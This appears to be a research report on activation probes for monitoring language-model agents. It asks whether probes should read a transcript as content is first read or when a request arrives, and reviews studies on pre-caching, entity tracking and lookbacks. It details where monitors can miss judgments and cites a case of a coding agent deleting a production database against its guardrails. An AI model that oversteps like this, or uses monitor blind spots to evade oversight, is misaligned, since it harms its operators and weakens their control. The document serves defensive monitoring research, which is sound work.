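# Sampling a transcript at read time or at query time in activation monitoring

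## How a language model processes a transcript and what a probe reads

Activation monitoring supervises a language model through its internal states as well as its text. As the model processes a transcript, each layer computes an activation, which is a long vector of numbers, for every piece of text. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these vectors and returns a score for a property of interest, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether an agent is about to destroy data. An activation monitor consists of one or more probes that run on a model in use and flag transcripts or actions.

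Developers already use such monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for cyber-offensive requests, and its findings informed a deployment in Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) covers probes that score a reply while the model is still writing it. Probes are attractive because the model already produces the activations they read, so the operator pays only to run the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that their chosen probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers it matched.

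However, a transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, each with its own activations. A monitor's developer has to choose a sampling position, the token or tokens whose activations the probe reads. The probe can find a judgment only where the model has made one. A model might judge content when it first reads it, when a later request makes the content relevant, or only when asked. The timing depends partly on training and partly on the architecture, and the architecture rules out some possibilities.

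### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process. Each token has a "residual stream", a running sum of its original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

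Each layer makes two additions. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token separately. For the token at position t entering layer ℓ, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) writes this as

x′ₗ(t) = xₗ(t) + aₗ(t)

xₗ₊₁(t) = x′ₗ(t) + mₗ(t)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The vector x at one position and one layer is the activation that a probe usually reads.

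In each attention layer, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's residual stream. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how strongly the first attends to the second, and the first token then receives a weighted sum of the values. Information passes from one token to another only through attention. Each value is a projection of the earlier token's state at that layer, so a later token can receive a conclusion if that state already contains it. Otherwise, the later token receives only the information needed to reach the conclusion, and the model has to do the remaining work in the layers that are left.

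### Causal attention and the key-value cache

Models that generate text from left to right use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this as hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ), meaning that the state at position t depends only on the text up to t. The model can use that state when it processes later tokens, but those tokens cannot change it.

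Ok and Lee also measured how much this lowers accuracy. They gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage and varied where the passage appeared in the prompt. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and answer options. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the options before it processes the passage. Blocking attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first prompts reduced accuracy to 42.5%. Repeating the options after the passage in the passage-last prompts raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

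The effect is not limited to models that use attention. FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right by a different mechanism, had a gap of 18.5 points, while Dream, a diffusion language model whose tokens can attend in both directions within a block, had almost no gap. The final token of the prompt can attend to both the options and the passage, yet the models still lost accuracy, so they can gather the information at the end, but imperfectly. Gemini 3 Flash's gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0 when it reasoned in text before answering.

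A model processes a transcript in two phases, which Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. During prefill, the model processes all the input text, and each attention layer writes every token's key and value to the key-value cache. During generation, the model produces one token at a time. At every layer, it compares the new token's query with all the cached keys, uses the cached values, and adds the new token's key and value to the cache. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and two bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, in the cache. A prompt of 128,000 tokens needs about 40 GiB.

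The cache holds keys and values, not the residual-stream vectors from which the model computed them. A monitor that needs the activation at an early token must therefore read it during the pass that produces it, save it, or have the model process the text again. This matters more when serving systems reuse the cache across requests that begin with the same text. They then skip prefill for the shared part, which according to *Tutti* (2026) cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%. Because new text is added to the end of an agent's transcript, the model processes an early document only once with this reuse, and a monitor that switches on many steps later has no fresh activations to read for it.

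Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is a single sequence of tokens in which control tokens show who is speaking. Just before the reply, the software for most chat models adds a short string that opens the assistant's turn and is the same in every conversation. This report calls it the assistant marker. Any difference between the marker's activations in two conversations must come from the preceding text or from the marker's position in the sequence, so the marker is a natural place to look for a summary of the prompt.

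### What a linear probe computes

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5, 1), and training on labelled examples had produced the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1. Then w·h = 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, adding b gives 2, and p is about 0.88. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. If the probe predicts a property well on new examples, the property is decodable from the activation. Only causal tests, which alter activations and observe the model's behaviour, can show that the model uses the property.

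A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Suppose four harmful transcripts score 0.95, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.40, and five harmless ones score 0.75, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four harmful transcripts and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. At 0.8, it flags no harmless transcripts but catches only two harmful ones.

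AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful transcript scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. A probe that scores transcripts at random gets 0.5 on average.

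A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes for harmful requests on 12 small models and reached a mean AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught 79.7% of harmful ones, while a dedicated safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%. Even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. A threshold also does not carry over safely from one dataset to another. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

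The sampling position affects what a probe learns. Llorente-Saguer trained one probe on activations combined across all the tokens of the prompt and another on only the last token's activations, at the same layer of the same models. The two probes' weight vectors were about 73 degrees apart, close to a right angle, yet each probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations. A probe finds a direction that works at its position, but that may not be the only direction in which the model represents harm.

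### A running example with five sampling positions

Suppose an agent is maintaining a company's website. Early on, it reads a note where an engineer wrote that the staging site, a private copy for testing, shares a database with the live site. Nothing in the task depends on this yet. Forty steps later, the user tells the agent to clear the staging database. Neither the note nor the request is harmful on its own, but carrying out the request would wipe the live site's data.

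A similar accident happened in April 2026, when a coding agent on a routine task in a staging environment deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

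A monitor could sample the example transcript at five positions.

| Position | Tokens | What the activation can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The note about the shared database | The text up to and including the note |
| P2 | The end of the later request | The note, the forty steps and the request |
| P3 | The assistant marker | The same, plus the signal that a reply comes next |
| P4 | The command that the agent generates | All of that, plus the part of the reply already written |
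| P5 | The token after a question that the monitor appends | The transcript so far and the question |

Read-time computation is the work the model does at P1, as it first processes the note. Query-time computation is the work it does at P2, P3 and P4, once the request has made the note relevant. At P5 the monitor causes the work by adding a question, such as whether the action would damage a live system. This special case is called elicited computation. The positions also differ in how much time they leave to act. A monitor at P2 or P3 finishes before the first token of the reply, an advantage that *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) notes for monitors that read the prompt. A monitor at P4 has to act after the model writes the command and before the command runs.

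Because attention is causal, the activation at P1 is identical whether the user later asks the agent to clear the staging database or to correct a spelling mistake, and so is any probe score computed from it. In Ok and Lee's terms, given the text up to the note, the activation carries zero information about the request. When danger arises only from the combination of note and request, the model can anticipate it at P1 but cannot compute it there. A monitor that raised alarms based on P1 alone would have to flag every run with such a note, including the great majority in which nobody deletes anything.

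This limit would not apply if the request came before the note, because the note's tokens could then attend to the request. It is less clear how much a model would use the request when processing the note. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judged short texts for grammar, plausibility and similar properties, with the instruction placed before the text, after it, or left out. Probe accuracy on the text's own tokens changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points on the output tokens. Blocking attention from the instruction to the text had little effect. The tasks did not involve hazards, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model processes a note differently when the request comes first.

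### What the model might store at the note

The model might work out more or less of the danger in advance. It might store a finished conclusion at P1. Given the causal limit, this conclusion would have to be conditional, such as "clearing staging would destroy live data", and the request at P2 would then only have to trigger it. The model might instead store only the facts that both sites use one database and that one of them is live, then retrieve those facts and infer the danger at P2 or later. It is also possible that the activations at P1 hold little beyond the words, so that the model has to relate the two sites to the database as well as infer the danger at later tokens.

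If the model has stored a conclusion at P1, a danger probe would succeed there and could mark the note for later attention. If P1 holds only the ingredients for that conclusion, a probe there could detect the sharing but not a judgment that it is risky, and a danger probe would have to be run at the request. If P1 holds only the words, a probe there would do little better than a keyword search.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar contrast. Models read sentences that place objects in seven boxes and then add, remove or move some of them. A final phrase names one box, and the model has to supply its contents. At the last token before the answer, one set of probes tested for the location of every object, whichever box the phrase named. A second set tested only for the contents of the named box, and a third for whether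 the text had mentioned an object. Success with the first set would suggest that the model tracks every object's location as it reads, while success with only the other two would suggest that it works out the named box's contents when asked. The results favoured the second explanation, though an object's location is a simpler matter than a risk to a database.

Training gives no direct reason to expect a stored warning, because a model learns to predict the next token, and the word after the note seldom depends on what someone might delete later. The model can still learn to prepare for later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a model computes something at one token to help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which what it computes for the current token also happens to help later. Small models did little pre-caching,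 and larger ones did more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a later study of the Gemma 2 model, found that pre-cached features contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens than features that served the current token, which favours breadcrumbs. But the study looked at most five tokens ahead, and the gap in the example is forty steps.

The choice of sampling position therefore depends on where the judgment "this would destroy live data" first becomes decodable. It may be present at P1 in conditional form. The model may instead assemble it from stored facts between P2 and P4, or not make it until a question at P5 prompts it.

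## The case that models work out what matters while reading

One argument for sampling at P1, where the agent first reads the note, is that training can encourage a model to consider the danger there, even though doing so helps little in predicting the next word. Training adds up the model's errors over a whole sequence, and work done at an early token can lower the error at a much later one.

### How training can reward early preparation

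In training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss at position t, written Lₜ, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The total loss L is the sum of L₁ to Lₙ. The model uses the same weights θ at every position, but imagine that each position s had its own copy, θₛ. Because attention is causal, Lₜ depends only on the copies θ₁ to θₜ. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine write the gradient as a sum over the copies, which amounts to

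∇L = Σₛ [ ∂Lₛ/∂θₛ + ∂Lₛ₊₁/∂θₛ + … + ∂Lₙ/∂θₛ ]

In each bracket, the first term concerns the model's prediction at position s. The remaining terms concern predictions at later positions, which computation at s can affect only through attention. These terms favour weights that store something at s that helps later predictions, even if it doesn't help the prediction at s. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, had made the same point informally, arguing that training rewards accuracy across the whole sequence, not only on the next token.

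Suppose a training text is an incident report that mentions a shared database on its first page and describes the loss of live data on its third. The third page is easier to predict if the model worked out what sharing the database implies when it was first mentioned. Training rewards this early inference through the terms that link the two pages, provided both pages are in the same training sequence.

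The training gradient for a sequence of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 terms for immediate predictions and 499,500 for later ones, but most of the later terms may be tiny. Wu and colleagues compared the two groups in Pythia-410M, an open research model, and found that the gradient from immediate predictions was consistently larger than the combined gradient from all later ones. Training therefore does reward preparation for later predictions, but less strongly than it rewards immediate prediction.

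Early preparation also helps because the later tokens have a fixed number of layers. Any work the model does at the note leaves more of those layers for the rest of the computation.

A model can also work out what matters while reading because it uses the same weights at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn call this "circuit sharing" in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. In some texts, a warning comes right after a mention of shared production data, so recognising the hazard helps the model predict the next words. Having learned to recognise it there, the model may compute the same feature at a note with no warning after it, even if the feature doesn't help predict any later token.

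### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs in small models

Wu and colleagues introduced "myopic" training to measure how much models rely on pre-caching. Later tokens still attend to earlier ones, but training ignores the effect of an earlier token's computation on later losses, so only the first term in each bracket of the formula above remains. A myopic model can use whatever information earlier tokens happen to hold (the "breadcrumbs"), but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. If it predicts much worse than a normally trained model, pre-caching matters.

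They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model received a random number xₙ and a switch that was on with probability p. It had to output xₙ when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when the switch was on. A two-layer model can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at position n, where the value is useless, and add up ten of these values in its second layer at later positions. A model that doesn't pre-cache has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

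Normally trained models learned to compute the sines before they were needed. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) at position n, and after the second it could also read the ten earlier sines. The models' error, scaled for how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. The result held even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines go unused (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Training can therefore teach a model to prepare information that it will seldom need, as with the note about the shared database. However, a small model has no other good way to do this task, and any need for a sine arises within ten positions.

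The result was different on ordinary text. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the normal model's next-token predictions. When a new model received the normal model's earlier states and had only to predict the next token, its loss was just 0.02 lower than the normal model's. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although these runs started from normally trained models and again used 64-token sequences.

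A monitor's probe can read a feature at P1 whether it is there by pre-caching or as a breadcrumb, but the mechanism affects which features to expect. If the engineer's note goes on to say that people should be careful, a representation of the danger helps to predict those words, so it is likely to be present as a breadcrumb. If the note moves on to another subject, the representation would be there only because of pre-caching or circuit sharing.

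### Later tests

Rofin and colleagues traced how individual features arise during training. For a given position, they split the gradient into three parts: a direct part that comes from the next token, a pre-cached part that comes from later tokens that attend to the position, and a shared part that does not pass through the position. They then measured how much each part moved the model towards a given feature.

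One of their tests used a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so tracking them doesn't help the model predict the next move. Probes could still read these squares, though less accurately than the ones that mattered. The direct part contributed nothing measurable to the representation of these squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts both contributed, the shared part probably more. The model represented these squares partly because it applied the same weights at positions where such information was useful.

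Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. The method may explain part of the difference, because they also kept later losses from training the weights that turn earlier tokens into keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed this. Grammatical features were about equally decodable with and without myopic training, but the position of a passage within its story, a more abstract property, depended on pre-caching.

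The researchers removed features one at a time from Gemma 2, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. Features for which one effect was unusually large relative to the other were more often about code or formal structure. Strengthening the features that mainly affected later tokens made the model write more code. An agent's transcript is largely code, commands and logs, so pre-caching may be more common there than in prose. However, the study's look-ahead result, described earlier, still supported the breadcrumbs explanation.

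Larger models show more signs of preparation, at least for their own next words. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a word the model has not yet written. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" before words like "accountant", while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying them where a model had failed made "an" more likely. This effect spans only one word, however. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

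Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if the representation causes the later word and also shapes the text leading up to it. In their example, a model represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is". If removing the representation stops the model from answering "Austin", the representation meets the first condition, but it fails the second because "is" would follow "Texas" anyway. Monitoring requires only the first condition. A representation of danger at the note would be useful even if it changed nothing until the request arrived.

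*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for information about upcoming text at the newline token, which has no content of its own. Across three model families, this information became decodable there as models grew, but its strength and the layers that held it varied between architectures. Even when the information was strongly decodable, the model did not necessarily steer its output from the newline.

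Recent models can also use filler tokens to improve their answers. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, answering maths problems without written reasoning, improved from 45% to 51% correct when meaningless text, such as a string of numbers, came before the answer. Models released before 2024 had shown no such gain. The filler comes after the problem, so the extra computation happens at query time. The result shows that large models can use computation at one position to prepare for a later one, but not that they do so before they know the question.

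### Facts about named people and places

Research on how models recall facts gives more direct evidence that they process content at its own tokens. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the account from earlier studies. In this account, early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. MLPs in the following layers then add facts about the person or place to that token's residual stream. Finally, the last token of the prompt attends to the name and extracts the relevant fact. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model can add facts at "Merkel" while reading, before it reaches the words that determine which one is needed.

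Hochman and colleagues tested at which layer this work ends, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the name's activations at one layer into every higher layer, so that the model could do no further work on the name. The lowest layer at which the model still gave the right answer was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. When they replaced the name's representation above that layer with that of a different entity, the model stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. Later tokens therefore depend on what the model has computed at the name.

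No single layer was enough. The smallest sufficient sets that the search found averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers. For more than 80% of the facts, the researchers found an alternative set that also worked, usually deeper in the network. Later tokens also used the name's states from lower layers. When they had access only to its final state, and none of the correct lower-layer states, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. A probe on one layer of one token may therefore miss information that the model later uses.

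The search for alternatives also tended to delay the computation to deeper layers, because it skips as many layers as it can at each step. When the researchers removed interfering activations from the skipped layers, the search finished even deeper, at about layer 18 in Llama and 21 in Qwen. The computation still happened at the name itself rather than at later tokens, so the finding is not evidence for query-time computation. It is also unclear whether models use the deeper routes in normal operation.

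A greater difficulty is that most of the prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the model has already read which fact is needed when it reaches the name. Too few prompts put the name first to show a clear difference. According to earlier work that Hochman and colleagues cite, when the name comes first the model can also retrieve facts at the words that specify the relation and at the end of the prompt. Models seem to do part of the retrieval at the name and to be able to do it later too. These findings all concern facts learned in training, whereas the note about the shared database would require the model to draw a new conclusion from the text it is reading.

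### Conclusions drawn from the text itself

The best-known early evidence that models work out what matters while reading comes from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied BART and T5, which use an encoder to process the input and a separate decoder to write the output. One set of texts described the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A linear probe read only the activations at the tokens of a beaker's initial description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and predicted what the beaker would contain after all the instructions. It was right for 75.5% of beakers with T5 and 75.0% with BART, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing changed.

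This result depends on bidirectional attention. In the BART and T5 encoders, tokens in the initial description can attend to the instructions that follow it. With causal attention they could not, so a probe on those tokens could at best predict how a beaker with those contents usually ends up.

Li and colleagues also studied text-adventure games, where a probe on the last mention of an object did better than one on the first. With T5, it recovered the complete game state in 58.6% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the first mention. A causal model could in principle do something similar at the last mention, because it has already processed the earlier events by then.

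The researchers also intervened on the encodings, which gives stronger evidence than probing alone. They encoded two versions of a beaker text, one in which the first beaker ended up empty and one in which the second did. They then replaced the encoded description of the second beaker in the first version with the one from the second version. The decoder behaved as if both beakers were empty. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions it wrote were consistent with this, up from 37.9% before the change. A language model can thus hold a worked-out state at the tokens that describe an object, and later text can depend on it. The study cannot show that a causal model works out such a state as it reads. Tang and colleagues' later box experiments tested this more directly and suggested that the models worked out a box's contents when asked.

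*Physics of Language Models* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a causal model works out all the dependencies between quantities in a maths problem before it reads the question. The 12-layer model learned to solve synthetic school maths problems in which some quantities depend on others, directly or through a chain. Its training solutions included only the steps needed for the answer. After the model had read the problem but before it read the question, a probe predicted with about 99% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities that the answer did not require.

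The design of the probe weakens that conclusion. To specify a dependency, the researchers cut the text off at the end of the problem, added the names of the two quantities, and read the activation at a marker after them. The names can attend to the problem, so the model may have worked out the dependency while processing them. A probe on the problem's own tokens would avoid this, since later text can't affect those activations. The experiment shows only that the model can produce the answer very quickly once given the two names. In the running example, this would be like sampling at P5 rather than P1.

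### Judgments that hardly depend on the instruction

The instruction experiments by Waldis and colleagues avoid this problem because their probes read the content's tokens with nothing added. They used models from the Llama-3.1, OLMO-2 and Qwen-2.5 families and five yes-or-no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it contained a stereotype, whether its reasoning made sense, whether it fitted common knowledge, and whether a claim about a short story agreed with the events in it. One common-knowledge item read "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent", with "child" replacing "parent" in the implausible version.

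The prompts without an instruction had four worked examples instead. At every layer, the researchers trained two linear probes to predict the correct answer, one on the average activation of the text's tokens and one on the average activation of the output tokens. As reported earlier, the choice of prompt barely changed probe accuracy at the text's tokens but changed it more at the output tokens. Accuracy peaked around layer 15 at the text's tokens and around layer 17 at the output tokens, which would fit information moving from the text to the output.

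When the text comes before the instruction, its tokens cannot attend to the instruction. Yet a probe on those tokens could read whether a sentence was grammatical or plausible almost as well as when the instruction came first. This is the clearest support in these studies for read-time computation in causal models. The pattern at the text's tokens was also similar in models with and without instruction tuning (later training to follow instructions), so it seems to come mostly from ordinary next-token training.

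The same experiments also support the opposing view, because the models' answers were more closely related to probe results at the output tokens than at the text's tokens. Waldis and colleagues measured the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between probe accuracy and the share of correct answers across models, tasks and prompts. It was 0.62 at the output tokens and −0.15 at the text's tokens. Models did not answer better in settings where probes could decode more information from the text's tokens. Within each task, probe results for individual examples correlated with the model's answers at both positions, but less strongly at the text's tokens. For common knowledge, the correlation was 0.29 at the text's tokens and 0.70 at the output tokens. The gap was smaller for grammar, where the wording largely determines the answer, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.56.

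An attention-blocking test supports the same division. The researchers put the instruction before the text and blocked the text's tokens from attending to it, but left the output tokens free to do so. Correct answers fell by 4.0 points and probe accuracy at the text by 0.8. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction, correct answers fell by 58.0 points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 at the text and 3.0 at the output. Some of the 58 points probably reflect lost formatting, since without access to the instruction the model may not answer "yes" or "no", but the information at the text was almost unchanged.

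A monitor that probes the content can therefore detect a property whatever the later request, but it poorly predicts whether the model will act on that property. The difference may grow as models improve. From the smallest to the largest Qwen-2.5 model, task information rose by 30% at the text's tokens and by 46% at the output tokens. Instruction tuning also added much more task information at the output tokens than at the text's tokens.

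None of the five tasks was a monitoring task. The texts were short, and each contained everything needed to judge it. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page is similar, because its purpose can be clear as soon as the agent reads it. A probe at P1 is most likely to work on this kind of content. The note about the shared database is different, and these experiments give no reason to expect that the model has already judged a deletion that nobody has requested.

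## The case that models gather what they need when a request arrives

A model reading a long document cannot predict which facts will matter later, so working out every consequence in advance would mostly be wasted effort. It could be more efficient to store the facts in a form that can be retrieved at later tokens, and to leave the inference until a request needs it. In the running example, the model would store only the facts at P1 and work out the danger somewhere between P2 and P4. Most of the evidence for this view comes from small puzzles, where researchers know exactly what the model has to work out and at which token it first has enough information.

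### Tracking the contents of boxes

The box task that Tang and colleagues used is a useful test because a reader can work out what is in every box before reaching the final phrase, which specifies the box in question. Here is a shortened version, with three boxes instead of seven: "The cup is in Box 0, the map is in Box 1, the coin and the key are in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the key from Box 2. Move the cup in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the". A person solving it by hand might update a table after each sentence.

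| After the sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | cup | map | coin, key |
| Put the ring into Box 1 | cup | map, ring | coin, key |
| Remove the key from Box 2 | cup | map, ring | coin |
| Move the cup to Box 1 | empty | map, ring, cup | coin |

The answer, in the last row, is the map, the ring and the cup. A model that kept such a table would have this row ready when it reached the final phrase. A model without a table could instead wait until the phrase names Box 1, then collect every object that was put there and leave out any that were removed.

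Tang and colleagues trained sets of probes at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects. In the example, the global probes, which predict locations, should output Box 1 for the map, ring and cup, Box 2 for the coin, and "not present" for the key. The local probes, which cover only the named box, should output "yes" for the map, ring and cup and "no" for the coin and key. The mention probes should output "yes" for all five objects.

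Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, and a probe can easily get those right, so the researchers also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes came close to 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the activation carries some information about the other objects, but not about which boxes they are in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

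The figure for the local probes overstates their performance. With seven boxes, most of the mentioned objects are outside the named one, so a probe that always answered "no" would score well above 50%. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the named box (recall), and 57% of their "yes" answers were right (precision), so the signal is real but noisy.

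The final token is also unlikely to hold a full table, because once the phrase has named Box 1, the model no longer needs the contents of Box 2, whether or not it tracked them earlier. Tang and colleagues therefore also looked at the earlier sentences. At the box number in "Put the ring into Box 1", the model can attend to everything it needs to conclude that Box 1 now holds the map and the ring. Probes that predicted the contents at that point from the box numbers had a recall of 29% and a precision of 13% in CodeLlama-13B, and 51% and 15% in Llama-3.1-70B. Most of their positive predictions were wrong, which suggests that the models did not keep a running record. However, these probes read only the last layer, where a token's activation may mainly serve to predict the next word, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

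Even without a running record, the model might work through the changes in order at the final token, one group of layers after another. The contents of Box 1 before the cup arrived would then be decodable in earlier layers than the contents afterwards. But in the examples that the models answered correctly, Tang and colleagues found that the earlier contents were decodable at about the same layers as the final ones, only less accurately, as one would expect if the model combines all the relevant sentences at once.

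### Marks that the model leaves while reading

The models did some work at the earlier sentences. When a sentence removes an object, the activation at the object's name acquires what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which probes could read most clearly at around layers 5 to 10. When the researchers erased this tag, CodeLlama-13B named the removed object as if it were still in the box. The activation at the box number in the same sentence carried similar information, but erasing it there did not bring the object back. The tag the model uses therefore marks the object as removed from every box, not just the one in the sentence. This causes no errors in the original puzzles, because each object appears in only one place.

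It does predict errors in other puzzles, and the researchers found them:

- When the text removed a hat from a box that did not contain it, CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of its actual box in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.
- When two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, the models lost the other pill as well in 56% and 27% of cases.
- When the text removed an object and then put it into a different box, CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%.

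Erasing the tag fixed 66% of CodeLlama-13B's errors with the hat and 73% with the pills, but only 24% with the returned object, where the model also has to put the two events in order.

A probe on such a tag could detect a change as soon as the model reads about it, but could not reliably show what is true afterwards. For example, an agent's log might record that someone disabled a backup and later enabled it again. This has the same structure as the puzzle with the returned object, and a monitor that relied on the early tag might treat the backup as still disabled.

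### How later tokens find earlier information

At the final token, the model has to retrieve the right facts from everything it has read. One way it does this is through a mechanism called the lookback, which Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) identified in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* by giving a model stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model then has to answer what one of them believes a container holds.

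The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2. Carla's label is a source reference. While the model reads the story, it copies this label to the token "coffee", where the label serves as an address. Next to the address, the model stores a payload, which is the information that a later token may need. When a question names Carla, the model also copies her label to the end of the prompt, where it serves as a pointer. The model copies the container's label to the same two places.

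Attention then connects the two copies. The pointer produces a query vector and the address produces a key vector. Their dot product is large because both come from the same label, so the final token attends strongly to "coffee" and receives the payload. If the scaled dot product is 4 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", and other tokens get negligible attention, "coffee" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 98% of the attention.

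In these stories, the model needs two lookbacks in a row. The payload of the binding lookback is only another label, "drink 2". That label is the pointer for the answer lookback, which fetches the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues located these steps among the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B.

| Layers | Where | What the activation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their own order labels |
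| 33–38 | Drinks | The labels of the matching character and container (address), and the drink's own label (payload) |
| By 34 | Final token | Copies of the labels that the question refers to (pointer) |
| 34–52 | Final token | The label of the right drink |
| From 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. Suppose one story mentions beer first and coffee second, and its answer is "coffee". The answer to another story is "tea", its first drink. When the researchers copied the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation held the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the coffee story. At those layers, the activation must have held a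 label meaning "the first drink". A probe at the final token therefore also has to read the right layer, because it would find a reference to the answer in the middle layers and the answer itself only in later layers.

Lookbacks require some read-time computation. The drink tokens come before the question, which cannot change them, so the model must store each address and payload before the question names a character. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this because the model cannot prepare for every possible question but can make important information easy to find.

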